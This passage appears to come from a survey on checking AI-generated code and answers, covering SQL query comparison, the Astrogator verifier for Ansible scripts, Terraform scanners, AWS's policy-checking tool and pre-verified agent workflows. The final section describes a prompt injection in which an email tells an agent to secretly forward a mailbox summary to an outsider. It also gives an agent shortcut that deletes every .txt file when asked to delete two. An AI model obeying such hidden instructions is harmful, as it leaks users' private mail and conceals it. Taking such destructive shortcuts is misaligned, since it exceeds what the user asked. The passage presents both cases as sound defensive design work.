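The operator can also have the model write several queries independently and compare them. VeriPIE, by Jha and colleagues, generates 16 candidates per question and groups those that return the same result on the current database. It then uses SpotIt+ with a bound of 2 to look for other databases on which queries in the same group return different results. On Spider's 1,034 development questions, the complete system chose a correct query 72.05% of the time, compared with 71.28% when it relied only on results from the current database. The difference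 is eight questions in a single run, which could easily be chance. All the candidates came from the same language model, so they may share a misunderstanding. Jha and colleagues say that agreement does not prove that a query matches what the user wanted.

Searching for disagreements may be more useful than the gain in accuracy suggests, because each one can become a question for the user, as in TiCoder. The head of sales can answer this without knowing what NULL means: "One order has no customer attached. Customer 2 has no orders. Should customer 2 be on the list?" Jha and colleagues propose showing such databases to users but have not tested the idea. A system could also decline to answer when its candidates disagree. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) counts refusals separately from queries that ran but gave wrong answers.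 This is more useful to a business than a single accuracy figure, because a wrong total can end up in a board report, while a refusal only takes a little time.

*The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports tests of a method that replaces the solver with another language model, which is asked to describe a database on which two queries differ. The method wrongly rejected about 32% of correct queries.

Many companies have an approved definition of the figure in question, which is better than a second guess. Suppose the shop sells a coat in January and refunds it in February. One definition of revenue subtracts the refund from February's figure, and another subtracts it from January's. If the shop switches to the second definition, an old query that subtracts only refunds dated January is wrong for January, but it still gives the right number until a January sale is refunded in a later month.

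*Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks queries against such definitions. Its program creates small sets of sales, payments and refunds that obey the business's rules, calculates the correct figure for each set directly from the definition, and compares it with the query's answer. In the main experiment, 144 of 192 pairs of a query and a definition did not match, but in 63 of those 144 the query still gave the right figure on the current data. With eight test sets per query, the program caught 137 of the 144 and raised no false alarms on the 36 pairs that had agreed throughout. The remaining 12 pairs stayed unresolved. The researchers wrote the definitions and the data themselves, and a real company's accounts would probably be messier.

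A query that passes gets the verdict "not refuted" because eight small sets of invented sales cannot cover every case. If a company already has software that calculates revenue from the approved definition, Zhu and colleagues recommend that the head of sales get the figure from that software, which is simpler than having a model write a query.

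## Server administration scripts: a specification the user can read

A system administrator who asks a model for a script seldom has another script to compare it with, whereas an analyst may already have a correct query. With Astrogator, a system Councilman and colleagues presented in 2025, the administrator instead confirms a short formal sentence, such as `delete files in /home/mydata/web`, and the system checks the model's script against it.

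This sentence is the specification, and the researchers expect users to notice an intent gap in it because it reads almost like English.

### One script, many servers

Ansible is a widely used tool for administering servers. An administrator writes a file called a playbook, which lists tasks such as copying a file or creating a user account. One machine, the controller, reads the playbook and carries out the tasks on other machines, the remotes. Each task calls a module, which is prewritten code for one kind of job.

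If a playbook runs on 200 servers, a wrong line does its damage 200 times. The damage can also remain after the script finishes. When Councilman and colleagues tested model-written playbooks, they restored their virtual machines from a saved copy after every run so that one script could not affect the next test. An operator can rarely do that with servers that customers are using, because restoring an earlier copy discards any data saved since. Finding the fault can also take time. *The Ultimate Configuration Management Tool?* (2025), a study of the problems Ansible users encounter, recommends that Ansible show more precisely where a failure occurred.

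### From the request to the formal query

One of the researchers' tasks is "Move the file at /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt". As a formal query, it becomes:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
  to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

Every query follows a small grammar of verbs, descriptions and arguments, with optional conditions, as in `if os is Debian and reboot required then reboot`. The user reads the query and confirms or rejects it. A language model then writes the playbook from the English request without seeing the query, so the playbook and the query are separate interpretations of the same request.

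The researchers wrote all the queries by hand, but they expect that a language model could write them in a finished product. If the same model wrote both the script and the queries, only the user's confirmation could catch a misreading common to both.

Ordinary users can't confirm some technical facts. For example, on Debian, a version of Linux, the package that contains the Python library numpy is called `python3-numpy`. A user who didn't know this could only guess whether a query containing that name was right. The query therefore uses `install numpy`, and a knowledge base supplies the package name for each operating system, along with the locations of common configuration files and similar details. The researchers filled the knowledge base by hand because a language model might supply a plausible but incorrect name.

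### Moving a file, step by step

A correct playbook for the move could contain these two tasks:

```
- ansible.builtin.copy:
    src: /scratch/file.txt
    dest: /home/user/data.txt
    remote_src: true
- ansible.builtin.file:
    path: /scratch/file.txt
    state: absent
```

The line `remote_src: true` makes Ansible look for the original on the remote machine. Without it, Ansible takes the file from the controller. The second task deletes the original.

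Astrogator translates both the query and the playbook into the State Calculus, a small language for describing what a program reads and changes on a machine. A machine's state consists of things that may or may not exist, such as files and users, and the values attached to them, such as a file's owner or content.

A symbolic interpreter then works through each translation without touching a real machine. It starts out knowing nothing about the machine and uses placeholders for whatever it has to assume:

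1. The copy task needs `/scratch/file.txt`. The interpreter cannot know whether this file exists, so it follows both possibilities separately.
2. If the file exists, it has some unknown content c. The interpreter records a change: `/home/user/data.txt` now has content c.
3. The second task adds another change: `/scratch/file.txt` no longer exists.

The outcome is a set of pairs (I, Δ), where I is what the program assumes about the machine at the start and Δ is the list of changes it makes. In the case where the file exists, the pair is:

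I: `/scratch/file.txt` exists and has content c
Δ: `/home/user/data.txt` has content c, and `/scratch/file.txt` does not exist

The last step, unification, compares the pairs from the query with those from the playbook. In simplified form, the playbook passes if

for every (I, Δ) of the query, the playbook has a pair (I′, Δ′) such that I′ is consistent with I and Δ′ includes every change in Δ

The query and the playbook above produce the same pair, so Astrogator accepts the playbook. If the model had omitted the second task, Δ′ would lack the deletion and Astrogator would reject the playbook, even though an administrator who checked only for the new file would accept it.

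Unification is allowed to fill in the playbook's placeholders but not the query's. If the query is `if os is Debian then install git` and the playbook installs git without checking the operating system, the playbook's operating system is a placeholder, and unification sets it to Debian. If the query leaves the operating system open, the playbook must work on every operating system.

Δ lists the changes a program makes, not the machine's final state. A playbook that only checked whether the new file was already there, and did nothing if it was, would therefore fail.

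### What happened with 1,260 scripts

The researchers assembled 21 tasks, mostly from popular questions on programming forums, and asked six models for ten scripts each per task, 1,260 in total. The models were GPT-4 and five open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The researchers ran the scripts on virtual machines with Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, and counted a script as correct only if it passed every test on every system the task covered. They judged the scripts for one task by hand because that task involved downloading a file from an address that doesn't exist.

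| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scripts | 277 (82.9%) | 57 | 334 |
| Incorrect scripts | 70 | 856 (92.4%) | 926 |

An operator reads the table in reverse, starting from the verdict and asking whether the script is correct. Of the 347 accepted scripts, 70 were wrong, or one in five. Almost three quarters of the unfiltered scripts were wrong, so this is a large improvement, but acceptance alone is not enough reason to run a script on live servers.

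The 92% probably also overstates how well the verifier tells correct scripts from incorrect ones. Of the 926 incorrect scripts, 643 had a syntax error, failed while running or never finished, and an administrator would have noticed most of those on any test machine. The researchers had told the models not to use shell commands, which Astrogator cannot analyse, but 130 scripts contained them. Astrogator rejected all 130 without a real check, although nine were correct.

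The models are old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gets 90% of its scripts right and Astrogator's error rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 scripts, Astrogator would accept about 746 of the 900 correct ones and 8 of the 100 incorrect ones, so about 1% of accepted scripts would be wrong. It would reject about 154 correct scripts and 92 incorrect ones, so more than 60% of rejections would be false alarms. The error rates might change, though, since a better model's mistakes could be harder to detect.

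### Correct scripts that Astrogator rejected

In 39 of the 57 cases, Astrogator accepted only one of several valid solutions. For a task that sets an environment variable, it accepted the line `LC_ALL=C` but rejected the equivalent `LC_ALL="C"`. It required the address of a code repository to end in `.git`, though the address also works without it. It accepted only one of the two folders where the program zsh can legitimately be. The other 18 scripts used features that Astrogator doesn't support. Half of these were the scripts with shell commands, and the researchers think they could easily add support for the features used in the rest.

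A false rejection wastes time because an administrator has to read the script or ask the model for another one. Asking again may not help if the model keeps writing quotation marks that the verifier doesn't accept. For the environment variable, Astrogator rejected 22 of 27 correct scripts. For a task about granting administrator rights without a password, it rejected all seven. An administrator who checks a few such rejections and finds nothing wrong will soon stop reading them carefully.

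### Incorrect scripts that Astrogator accepted

Forty-nine of the 70 false acceptances came from one task, "Copy the file /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt". The researchers meant for the file to be copied within the remote machine. All 60 scripts for this task were wrong, and the researchers report that the models only ever copied the file from the controller.

Astrogator accepted most of these scripts because they would do the right thing if the controller had a file with the same name and content. In the formula, the content of the controller's file is a placeholder in the playbook, so unification could set it equal to the content of the remote file.

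Astrogator can list such assumptions for the user, who could then object that the controller has no such file. The evaluation left this step out and accepted every script that passed unification. Of the 70 false acceptances, 61 depended on an assumption that didn't hold on the test machines, such as the existence of a certain user, so an attentive user might have caught many of them.

The query for this task should have exposed the problem earlier. The researchers use this very request as an example of ambiguous English, because it could mean a copy within the remote machine or a copy in either direction between it and the controller. But the query in their benchmark reads:

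```
copy file from "/scratch/file.txt" to "/home/user/data.txt"
```

This query doesn't name a machine either. It has exactly one meaning for the program, but a user reading it would learn nothing that wasn't already in the English request. The grammar allows the word `remote` here, as the query for the move shows, and a stricter version could require it.

Seven other scripts did more than the user wanted. Four were supposed to create a file only if it didn't exist, but overwrote it if it did. Three were supposed to restart the machine if necessary, but always restarted it. All seven satisfy the formula because Δ′ has to include the changes in Δ but may contain others. The researchers allow extra changes because a script that downloads a code repository may sensibly install git first. They suggest reading every "if" in a query as though it ended with "otherwise change nothing", which would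 have ruled out all seven scripts.

These acceptances are far more expensive than false rejections. If an online shop's servers all restart at once because of a playbook that a verifier has approved, customers can't order anything until they are back. An overwritten configuration file may go unnoticed until the next time a program reads it. (The last two false acceptances came from an Ansible feature that Astrogator ignores and from one that Ansible's manual seems to describe incorrectly.)

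### Can users read the specification?

Astrogator's guarantee depends on users understanding the queries, but the study did not test whether they do. The researchers wrote the queries and ran the verifier on them without involving users. Evidence from other formal languages suggests that users may misunderstand the queries.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check specifications for robots playing capture the flag. Each participant saw a game board and a set of formal rules, and decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among the three possible answers. They tended to approve the rules, which helped when the rules guaranteed a win, but when the rules allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but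 tended to be overconfident.

For some of the questions, the researchers replaced the symbols with English text, one condition per line, but this made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

Users would probably do better with Astrogator's queries than with these game rules, because `delete files in /home/mydata/web` is easier to check against one's own wishes than a rule book is. However, near-English may bring its own problem. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formal specification mentioned familiar things. Because "copy" is such a familiar word, a user may never wonder which machine the file comes from.

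Other studies of readability mostly recruited people with technical training. In *SpecSyn* (2026), participants who had learned a verification tool in coursework rated model-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. Their ratings show that they found the specifications clear, but they could still have misread them. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) had people rate specifications derived from food-safety law and written in Gherkin, a format of near-English sentences beginning with "Given", "When" and "Then". The researchers chose raters with a software background because food-safety experts might lack the skills to judge the format. If those experts do lack the skills, near-English wording alone does not enable the people who know the rules best to check a specification.

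*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes that the model add a brief explanation linking each part of the requirement to a part of the formula. This could help, but a model that misinterprets the requirement may well produce a convincing explanation of the wrong formula.

Judging concrete examples seems to work better than reading a specification. Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested this in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* with regular expressions, short formulas that describe patterns in text, such as valid dates. One group of 50 people had to choose the correct formula from a list of four or say that none was correct. Two other groups used a tool called PICK, which, like TiCoder, asks the user to judge examples on which the candidates disagree. PICK eliminates a candidate after two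 of the user's answers contradict it.

| Task | Reading the formulas | Judging examples, formulas visible | Judging examples, formulas hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no candidate correct) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The improvement was large for the first and third tasks. For variable names it could be due to chance, and for times it was statistically significant only with the formulas hidden. In the reading group, 13 people said they used regular expressions regularly, but none of them solved both of the tasks on which that group did worst. Prasad and colleagues also report clear gains for access-control policies. All the participants had some programming experience, so the study doesn't show how a business stakeholder would do.

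An administrator could confirm a copy task in the same way, by answering a question such as "If the file is on the remote machine but not on the controller, should the script still be able to copy it?" The administrator wouldn't need to know about `remote_src` to answer, and the answer would have ruled out the misreading behind the copy scripts.

### The cost of a narrow language

Astrogator's queries can be short because Ansible has a limited subject. Most of what the system handles concerns files, users and software packages, which server administrators already have words for. Ansible's loops are also simple enough for the interpreter to handle. The researchers doubt that the approach would carry over to a general language such as Python or C, where a readable query language would either leave out much of what programs do or fill up with technical detail.

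People have to maintain Astrogator's knowledge base. When a new version of an operating system moves a configuration file, an outdated entry makes Astrogator reject scripts that use the new location and accept scripts that use the old one. They also have to write a description of every Ansible module by hand, because the manuals explain important details only in prose and the modules' code is too intricate to extract the behaviour from. Both the knowledge base and the descriptions are part of the trusted base, so a mistake in either can make Astrogator accept a wrong script.

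This is probably too much work for a single company with a few dozen playbooks. It would make more sense for an operating-system vendor or the Ansible community, which could maintain one knowledge base for thousands of users and perhaps fill part of it from existing package lists, as the researchers suggest. Shell commands would remain a gap. The State Calculus could describe them in principle, but someone would have to specify what each one does.

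### Terraform: rules instead of queries

Much of the 2026 research on this kind of code concerns Terraform, a tool that sets up rented servers, networks and storage from a written description. Mistakes in these descriptions are a known danger, whether a person or a model writes them. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) cites industry analyses that attribute nearly 23% of cloud security incidents to misconfigured resources.

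*IaC-Guard-V* (2026) uses ready-made rules, so no user has to confirm a specification. It tested models by asking them to repair 70 faulty files for Terraform and for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. A repair passed if the file was still valid, the fault was gone and no new one had appeared. In 630 runs, every repaired file was valid, but with a single attempt only 32–50% of the repairs passed all three checks. An open model with access to the checks did better than the strongest commercial model without them, and cost much less.

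"Verification" in *IaC-Guard-V* means only that a scanner found none of the problems on its list. A scanner can detect publicly readable storage, but not that the model has requested twenty servers when the user asked for two. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) also requires a Terraform file to comply with the organisation's own policies, which someone there has to write.

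*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) comes closer to Astrogator. Language models first produce a structured description of the resources and the connections between them. A program turns this into Terraform, and the system translates the Terraform back to check that it matches the original description. This would catch an error in the translation, but not a request that the models misread at the start. The system also calculates the cost of the resources, which should expose the twenty servers if the user has set a budget. It then tests the deployment in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment.

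Trying the scripts out first would also have exposed nearly all of Astrogator's 70 false acceptances, since the researchers found the errors by running the scripts. But the trial machine has to resemble the live ones, because a playbook that overwrites an existing configuration file looks correct on a machine that doesn't have the file yet.

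## Business policies: turning written rules into logic

Many companies already have a specification for their chatbots in a handbook written in English, which sets out rules such as who is entitled to leave or a refund. A company can translate its handbook into logic once and then check thousands of answers against that translation, whereas Astrogator's users confirm a new formal sentence for every task.

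A chatbot's answer to a policy question, such as "Can I take parental leave?", becomes an executable output when a machine acts on it before anyone has looked at the case. For example, a personnel system might book the leave, or an insurer's system might pay a claim. The answer is only advice if a clerk reads it and then makes the decision.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a tool for this called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the system works and how it performed in tests. The system, called ARc in the paper, is "neurosymbolic" because it combines language models with formal logic.

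### From the handbook to the rules

A language model goes through the policy document piece by piece and turns what it can into variables and rules. Each variable has a type: true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, or one value from a fixed list, such as the kinds of leave. Most rules have an if-then form. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule for an employee who works full-time and has been with the company for more than 12 months:

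```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

Each variable also has an English description, which the language models later use to interpret people's questions. AWS recommends describing `tenureMonths` as the number of complete months of continuous employment. Combined with AWS's rule, this description creates a small intent gap. Someone who joined a year and two weeks ago has worked for more than 12 months but has only 12 complete months, and the rule requires more than 12. This employee would not be eligible until two weeks later, when the 13th month is complete.

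A domain expert, such as the head of personnel, is supposed to find mistakes like this. The expert can read the rules in English. A program writes this English from fixed templates, because a language model might restate a rule wrongly. A report links each rule to the policy sentences it came from, and a separate check looks for unused variables and contradictory rules.

Reading every rule becomes impractical for long documents. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. The expert can therefore also write sample questions and answers with expected verdicts, or judge whether the outcomes are right in situations that an SMT solver generates from the rules.

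### What "after a year" can mean

Let M be the rules of the policy, P the facts stated in the question and answer (the premises), and C the conclusion that the answer draws (the claim). The claim follows from the policy if

M, P and not-C cannot all be true together

The solver searches for values that make all three true. If there are none, the answer is valid.

Suppose the handbook has two sentences on the subject: "Full-time employees may take parental leave after a year. Nobody else may take it." On one reading, this means a year with the company:

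eligible if and only if (full-time now and months employed ≥ 12)

Three employees ask whether they can take leave, and the chatbot tells all three that they can.

1. The first works full-time and joined 18 months ago. The solver looks for a case in which she is not eligible, but the rule makes her eligible, so no such case exists. The answer is valid.
2. The second works full-time and joined three months ago. Here M, P and C cannot all be true together, so the answer is invalid.
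3. The third joined two years ago and does not mention his hours. He is eligible if he works full-time and not eligible otherwise, so the answer is undetermined. The solver returns both cases, and the chatbot can ask him about his hours.

The second verdict depends on the sentence "Nobody else may take it." AWS's if-then rule describes one way to become eligible but does not rule out other ways. Under that rule alone, the second employee could still be eligible for some other reason, so the verdict would be undetermined.

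"After a year" could also mean a year of full-time work. The table shows the verdict on the answer "yes" under each reading.

| What the employee states | A year with the company | A year of full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Joined 18 months ago, always full-time | Valid | Valid |
| Joined 3 months ago, always full-time | Invalid | Invalid |
| Joined 18 months ago, full-time for the last 6 | Valid | Invalid |
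| Joined 18 months ago, full-time now | Valid | Undetermined |
| Joined 2 years ago, hours not mentioned | Undetermined | Undetermined |

Every verdict in the table is logically correct for its column, but only someone who knows what the company meant can choose the column.

The solver also has to check first that the rules and the premises don't contradict each other. If they do, M, P and not-C can never be true together, whatever C is, so every answer would count as valid. ARc reports such cases as impossible.

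An and colleagues encountered this when they translated Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first states that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, then lists exceptions further down, including one for passengers who were denied boarding. The language model had turned both the general statement and this exception into unconditional rules, so when a test question concerned a passenger who had been denied boarding, ARc reported a contradiction and named the two rules.

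People had to settle other points themselves. For example, under the policy, passengers may get a refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether those who took the delayed flight anyway can claim it.

Revising the rules took several hours. Before the revision, ARc approved 13 of 62 test answers, two of them wrongly. Afterwards it approved 20, all correctly, but still failed to approve 24 of the 44 correct answers. Twenty approvals are too few to establish that ARc makes no mistakes on this policy. If one in ten of its approvals were wrong in the long run, it would still get 20 in a row right about 12% of the time. The researchers also held out only about a third of the tests from the revision.

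### Three translations of every answer

Before the solver can check an answer, a language model has to translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. ARc has three models do this independently and then uses the solver to compare their translations. Two translations can be written differently and still match. For example, if months are whole numbers, "more than 17 months" and "at least 18 months" are equivalent.

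The confidence in a translated claim is the share of the translations that support it:

confidence = (translations that imply "if P, then C" and allow P to be true) / (all translations)

The second condition excludes impossible premises, from which any claim would follow. By default, all three translations must agree. If they don't, ARc reports the answer as ambiguous and gives two of the interpretations and a situation in which they differ.

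This can catch a model that turns "a year and a half" into 15 months, but not the wrong reading of "after a year", because the policy's rules and variables are already fixed when the models translate the answer. If the rule uses months with the company, all three models will fill in that number, and ARc will approve the leave with full confidence.

### Ten faulty approvals

To test ARc, An and colleagues used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They started with 391 questions about 59 documents and added faulty answers by removing conditions, reversing the answer or combining contradictory conditions. This gave 377 correct answers and 186 that a checker should not approve. They tested each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the rules beforehand.

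The paper compared ARc with model judges, which are language models that take the document and an answer as input and directly classify the answer as right or wrong. The judges in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
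| Model judges, three verdicts agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| One model judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% |

Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker approves. An and colleagues define soundness as

soundness = 1 − (faulty answers approved / all decisions)

They chose soundness as the measure because customers with thousands of daily conversations want to know how likely any one conversation is to end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that a checker can score well by approving very little; one that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100%.

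The effect is large. If a company used the three agreeing judges but discarded half of their approvals at random, about 183 correct and 15 faulty approvals would remain, for a soundness of 99.1% and a recall of 16.2%. That would put the judges above the researchers' 99% soundness target, with slightly better recall than ARc. ARc does better at its own level of soundness, because to get down to ten faulty approvals, the company would have to discard two thirds of the judges' approvals and would keep only about 122 correct ones.

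About one in 18 of the answers ARc approved was faulty, compared with one in 13 of those the agreeing judges approved. That difference could be due to chance, because ARc approved only ten faulty answers, and some of those may be the same answer in different runs.

The rate in a real company also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If 5% of its answers were faulty, instead of the third in the test, and ARc's error rates stayed the same, then out of 10,000 answers it would approve about 1,420 correct and 9 faulty ones. The other 8,570 or so would need revision or review by a clerk. The researchers caution that real chatbots may make different mistakes from the mechanically created ones in the test.

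ARc's feedback can reduce the clerks' share of the work. With policies from six businesses, ARc approved 9% of answers at first and 46% after a language model had revised them up to three times. But repeated revision gives faulty answers more chances to pass. ConditionalQA includes 14 questions that the documents cannot answer. After up to ten revisions, ARc had approved an answer to one of these questions, and the agreeing judges had approved answers to nine.

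The solver's main advantage over a judge is that it considers every combination of the rules. In one of the researchers' examples, a senior has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot answers that this is not enough. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed, since the price with the senior discount is $35.75. But the visitor can also buy $15 of park credit for $9. Using credit reduces the discount and raises the admission fee to $38.13, but the visitor spends only $35.34 in total, including the $9 and the 10% tax on money spent. The solver found this option, while Opus 4.1 had dismissed the credit without calculating the total.

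Even this result depends on how one reads the policy, which charges the tax on "the final expense". If that phrase means the admission fee, the route with credit costs $35.94, more than the $35.75 without it, so the chatbot was right.

### Why the guarantee remains statistical

The solver's reasoning is exact, so if the rules match the policy and the translation matches the conversation, an answer that ARc marks as valid follows from the policy. But language models write both the rules and the translations, so the 99.4% is an average over the questions and documents tested, and the figure could be different for another company's handbook.

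A single translation led to 27 faulty approvals out of 558, or about 5%, while ARc, which uses three, made ten. If the three translations went wrong independently, they would all be wrong at once less than once in the whole test. Some of the ten may come from mistakes in the rules, which all three translations share, and others from models misreading a sentence in the same way.

A wrong translation can also lead to the expected verdict. If a model turns "18 months" into 15, the employee is still eligible, and nobody notices the mistake until it affects someone who has worked for less time. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) point out that no method can detect such errors from the verdict alone. They trained a language model to judge whether a translation matches the text. It scores a correct translation above an incorrect one about 96% of the time, compared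 with 86% for a vote among five samples. The trained model is a useful filter, but it too is statistical.

Voting can also select a wrong formula. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) had a model write several formulas for each of 64 security rules for cloud services. For 44 rules, all the formulas were equivalent. For 5 of the other 20, the most common formula would have allowed a violation. ARc requires unanimity, which is stricter than a majority vote, but it does not put the company's rules through such a vote.

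Acar and Goldweber's method arranges the formulas from strict to lenient and asks a language model, one step at a time, whether the next formula is still strict enough. It chose a safe formula in all 20 disputed cases, although the researchers later confirmed three unsafe choices in a larger set of 152 rules. The stricter formula is safer for security rules. But the stricter reading of the parental leave rule, which requires a year of full-time work, is safe only for the company, because an employee whom the company wrongly turns down loses leave they were entitled to.

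### What Amazon claims, and what the operator has to add

AWS's advertising goes further than the research. The preview announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), said that such tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". The launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure. In An and colleagues' test, only ARc's soundness was above 99%. ARc detected 15% of the correct answers, and its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42%.

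Nobody outside Amazon seems to have published a test of the product. An and colleagues, with one exception, list AWS as their employer, and their extended version of ConditionalQA is not public, so others cannot repeat the measurement exactly. AWS is more candid in its technical documentation than in its advertising. It states there that the translation step may contain errors and that only the validation step is mathematically sound.

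The product reports its findings but blocks nothing, so an operator who wants a machine to act on approved answers needs their own software to stop the leave request unless the verdict is "valid". The verdict also covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who may hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the answer may count as valid.

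The premises also come from the conversation. If an employee claims to have joined 18 months ago but actually joined three months ago, the checks can still mark the answer valid. The company should take such facts from its own records, as with the amount paid in the refund function. It can then apply the reviewed rules directly to those records, without a model to translate the answer, and use the chatbot only to explain the decision. Automated Reasoning checks are more useful where the facts exist only in the conversation or where the answer is advice.

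### Is English good enough as a specification language?

Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS who works on the safety of AI agents, sees ARc as a sign of where programming is going. In *On the success of 'natural language programming'* (2025), he responds to the old objection that English is too ambiguous for programming by arguing that people have always specified almost all programs in natural language. Customers give programmers vague requests, and programmers work out what they mean by using their experience and asking questions, such as whether a "daily average" is the mean or the median. Language models let the computer take part in that conversation.

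Brooker sees a specification as the result of a loop, and he thinks critics are wrong to expect a perfect program from a single request. He concedes that some programs need exact answers, and that it may not be obvious when an answer is wrong and the loop has to continue. In those cases, he would return to a formal language or use a system like ARc, which restates the policy so that the customer can correct it.

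Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, object that natural language becomes inefficient when a task requires precision. They measure the cost of a description by its length. Let σ be the amount of information needed to get an acceptable result, Δ the overhead of using a general-purpose language for a specialised subject, H the information that fixes the result completely, and R the redundancy of the formal language. Then

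cost in natural language ≥ σ + Δ
cost in a formal language = H + R

The formal description is therefore shorter once σ exceeds H + R − Δ. σ is large for a leave policy that must give one definite answer for every employee, and small for a poem, because many poems would do. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the programming blog Haskell for all, makes the related objection that it is a misconception that specifications are simpler than the code.

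Both objections are reasonable, but the head of personnel can check a long English sentence more easily than a short formula in a language they never learned. The leave rule is short partly because the English description of `tenureMonths` has to explain what counts as a month of employment. Formalising a policy therefore moves some of the ambiguity from the rules to the variable descriptions, which AWS calls the most important factor in translation accuracy.

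Brooker's loop describes well how people find misunderstandings, provided that something prompts them to ask. If the language model has interpreted "after a year" as a year with the company, it may never create a variable for months of full-time work. Without that variable, none of the solver's test situations will include an employee who worked part-time for a year and full-time for the next six months, however many it generates. The head of personnel may well know such an employee, and would expose the problem by writing that case as a test before reading any of the rules.

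## Agent workflows and robot missions: checking a plan before it runs

Granting an employee leave is a single action, and a company can check it in isolation. Agents and robots carry out sequences of actions, and a sequence can break a rule even when each step looks harmless. For example, an agent may be allowed to fetch a user's mail and to send messages, but if it does both, it can send private mail to a stranger. Several research groups therefore have the model write out the whole sequence, which they check before any step runs.

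### A workflow that reads mail

*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) begins with an example of prompt injection. A user asks an agent to fetch and summarise her mail. One message contains instructions for the agent to send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address and not mention it. The agent sends the attacker this summary before the user sees her own. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text.

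The agent could ask the user to approve every tool call, but people soon click "Allow" without reading. A monitor could stop the agent when it tries to send the message. Meijer objects that the agent has already read the private mail by then, but this objection is weak here because the user asked it to. Checking in advance, as he prefers, makes more sense when stopping halfway does harm, for instance when an agent has cancelled a flight but not yet booked the replacement.

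Meijer's proposal is that the model write its whole workflow as a small program before it sees any mail. Suppose the user wants the summary to go to her assistant, Sam. In simplified notation, the program could be:

```
mails   := fetch_mail()
summary := summarize(mails)
send_email(to: "sam@shop.example", body: summary)
```

The names `mails` and `summary` are placeholders for results not yet known. An ordinary program later runs the three lines in order, so a malicious message in the mailbox cannot add a fourth line.

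The rule is that private mail must not reach an address outside the company. A checker can follow the data through the program without running it:

1. `mails` comes from the mailbox, so it is private.
2. `summary` is computed from `mails`, so it is private too.
3. The body of the message is private, so the address must belong to the company. It does, and the checker accepts the program.

If the program also sent the summary to an outside address, the checker would reject it before the agent fetched any messages. A model can write such a line without having read any mail, because the mail tool's description might contain a claim that compliance rules require a copy, or a malicious user might put the line in the request. Tools that search ordinary code for security holes, such as CodeQL, can trace data in this way, so finding the line does not require a theorem prover.

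The check covers where the summary is sent but not what it contains. `summarize` is itself a call to a language model, and a malicious message could still make that model leave something out. Meijer relies on conventional filters to guard against this.

The check is also harder when the address is a placeholder, for example when the user wants the summary sent to whoever asked for it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that splits the work between two models. One writes the plan from the user's request, and the other, which has no tools, extracts values such as addresses from untrusted text. CaMeLoT labels each value with its origin, and one of its sample rules allows direct messages only to trusted recipients. If a user asked the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting, this rule would reject the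 correct plan because the address comes from untrusted text.

### Deleting two files and nothing else

Meijer also describes a user who asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The model writes a single call, `delete_file("*.txt")`, to shorten the workflow. The call deletes every text file, but it still satisfies the obvious postcondition that the two files no longer exist.

The specification lacks a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the tool's contract, requiring that files that do not match the pattern remain as they were. He concludes that the shortcut then fails to verify, but this isn't quite enough, because the workflow's postcondition still requires only that two files be gone, and `*.txt` achieves that. The workflow needs a second frame condition, that every file except `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` remains. With both in place, a checker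 can accept two separate deletions and reject the shortcut. Astrogator lacked such a condition when it accepted scripts that restarted servers unnecessarily.

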